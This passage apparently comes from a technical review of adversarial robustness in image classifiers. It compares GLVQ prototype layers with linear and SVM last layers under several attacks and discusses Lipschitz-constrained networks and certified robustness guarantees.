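Khan and colleagues' MNIST results don't support their conclusion that the last layer mattered more than the penalty. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, replacing the linear layer with GLVQ raised the average perturbation from 0.91 to 1.57, while keeping the linear layer and adding the penalty raised it to 1.79. Under PGD at 0.20, GLVQ without the penalty failed like the others. The conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 results better, where fooling GLVQ took clearly larger perturbations than fooling the linear layer or the SVM, with or without the penalty.

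With one prototype per class, GLVQ is a linear rule on the same features as the other two, but its different training loss may have made its boundaries more robust. The boundary with the largest margin in the embedding may not be the most robust to changes in the image. Suppose the network stretches changes along one feature by a factor of 10 and along another by a factor of 1. An image perturbation of length 0.2 is then enough to reach a boundary 2 away along the first feature, while reaching a boundary only 1 away along the second takes a perturbation of length 1. GLVQ's boundaries may be of the second kind, which could also explain why it did better than an SVM trained for a large margin in the embedding.

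The attack may also have been weaker against GLVQ, because Khan and colleagues ran it with GLVQ's own loss, whose slope can point the wrong way. Against the linear layer and the SVM they used the softmax loss, whose slope in the embedding points towards the competing classes. A similar problem made one of the attacks on Pang and colleagues' class centres ineffective.

In the running example, the input at (−1, 0), which belongs to class A, has a GLVQ loss of −0.98. Moving it left to (−2, 0) raises the loss to −0.95, while moving it right to (0, 0) lowers it to −1. An attack that follows the slope therefore moves the input left, away from the boundary. The attack does a little better on an input at (0, 3), but the slope there points mostly upwards, so a step of length 1 brings the input only 0.29 closer to the boundary. In both cases, an attack using the softmax loss over the equivalent linear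 scores would move the input straight towards the boundary.

A misleading slope would probably matter most for FGSM, which takes a single step, and Khan and colleagues did find striking improvements under FGSM but more modest ones under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. If the Carlini-Wagner attack used a suitable loss, a misleading slope can't fully explain the improvements, because GLVQ also did better than the linear layer under that attack. But Khan and colleagues don't describe a separate loss for it.

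To attack the SVM, Khan and colleagues copied its weights into a linear layer. They could do the same with GLVQ, which also has an equivalent linear layer, and then attack all three last layers with the same loss. This would largely settle whether GLVQ's advantage comes from the loss used in the attack or from better-placed decision boundaries.

More random starts would help too, since Khan and colleagues used only one per image, and a PGD attack that fails from one starting point may succeed from another. They also name AutoAttack as a stronger test for future work. Its rescaled loss and gradient-free attack would reduce the risk that the result depends on the choice of loss. Another check that takes little compute would be to test GLVQ on perturbations made for the linear layer, since both use the same features.

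*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* shows that replacing the last layers of a trained network with a vote among the 75 nearest training images can have opposite effects on different datasets. For an ordinary network, the average perturbation needed to cause an error rose from 1.47 to 2.11 on MNIST but fell from 0.21 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 1.24 to 2.30. These figures are also hard to compare, because the nearest-neighbour versions faced a different attack from the original networks, and the paper notes that this attack probably doesn't find the smallest perturbation.

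### Networks with a built-in limit

One can also build a network that cannot make large stretches, rather than penalising them. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Networks commonly achieve this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A penalty can push the weights towards such matrices, but they are exactly orthogonal only if the layer's design or the training step enforces it.

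Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant don't need prototypes to give robustness guarantees. If the network that computes the class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 1/√2 times the gap between the two highest scores can change the predicted label. Training still has to make that gap large. According to Brau and colleagues, the guarantees are otherwise correct but cover only perturbations of nearly zero size.

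Current results are far ahead of those from Khan and colleagues' small networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with about half a billion parameters on CIFAR-10 and additional generated images. It classified 92.7% of clean photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 81.7% for perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.14 and 55.8% for 0.42. For comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the labels assigned by Khan and colleagues' GLVQ model with perturbations averaging 0.194. The difference in network size makes this an unfair comparison of methods, but the *LipNeXt* results give an idea of what is possible without prototypes.

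Researchers have combined prototypes with networks that have a known limit on stretching, but mostly for other purposes or on a small scale. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* includes a classifier that finds the single nearest training image in the embedding of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means the network never stretches a distance. The guarantee again depends on the margin. On MNIST, the classifier certified 81.0% of digits against perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5 when it compared raw pixels, but only 26.7% when it compared the network's most compressed features, although accuracy on clean digits rose from 96.8% to 97.5%. The network shrank many distances, including those between classes, so the margins shrank too.

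A limit on shrinking would address this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, a deep classifier that chooses the class with the nearest centre. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaced DUQ's network with one that has built-in limits on both stretching and shrinking. The aim was to recognise uncertain predictions, so the later paper doesn't show how well the combination would hold up under attack.

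*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) limits how far an existing network can stretch a small change by averaging the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. If every embedding has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged embedding has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/(πσ²)). With σ = 1 this is about 0.8, so an image whose averaged embedding is 0.4 from the boundary has a guaranteed radius of 0.5. As with other forms of randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

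Pautov and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds and other objects, using the average embedding of a few examples as each class's prototype. Their formula for the distance to the boundary divides by the square of the distance between two prototypes, but it should divide by the distance itself. For prototypes 0.5 apart, this error doubles the result. Their pseudocode contains the same formula, so their certified accuracies may be too high if their program used it.

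The perceptual guarantee that Voráček and Hein computed with AlexNet did not cover small pixel changes. A built-in limit could also fix this. *LipSim* (2023) trains a network with a constant of 1 to imitate an existing measure of how similar two pictures look. A change of length r to one picture can then change its measured distance to another by at most r. If a classifier used this measure to compare pictures with stored prototypes, its margin would be a valid guarantee against pixel changes.

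This approach is harder to use for prototype text classifiers. Brau and colleagues explain that ordinary attention, the central mechanism in models such as BERT, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Networks with built-in limits would also allow a cleaner comparison of last layers. One could freeze such a network, fit a linear layer, an SVM and GLVQ to its features, and calculate the exact distance from each embedding to each classifier's decision boundary. Dividing these distances by the network's Lipschitz constant would give certified radii for all three, without a choice of attack that could favour one of them. The certified radii might still fall short of the true ones by different amounts, because the network may stretch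 some directions less than others, so one would also want to attack all three with the same loss. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind.
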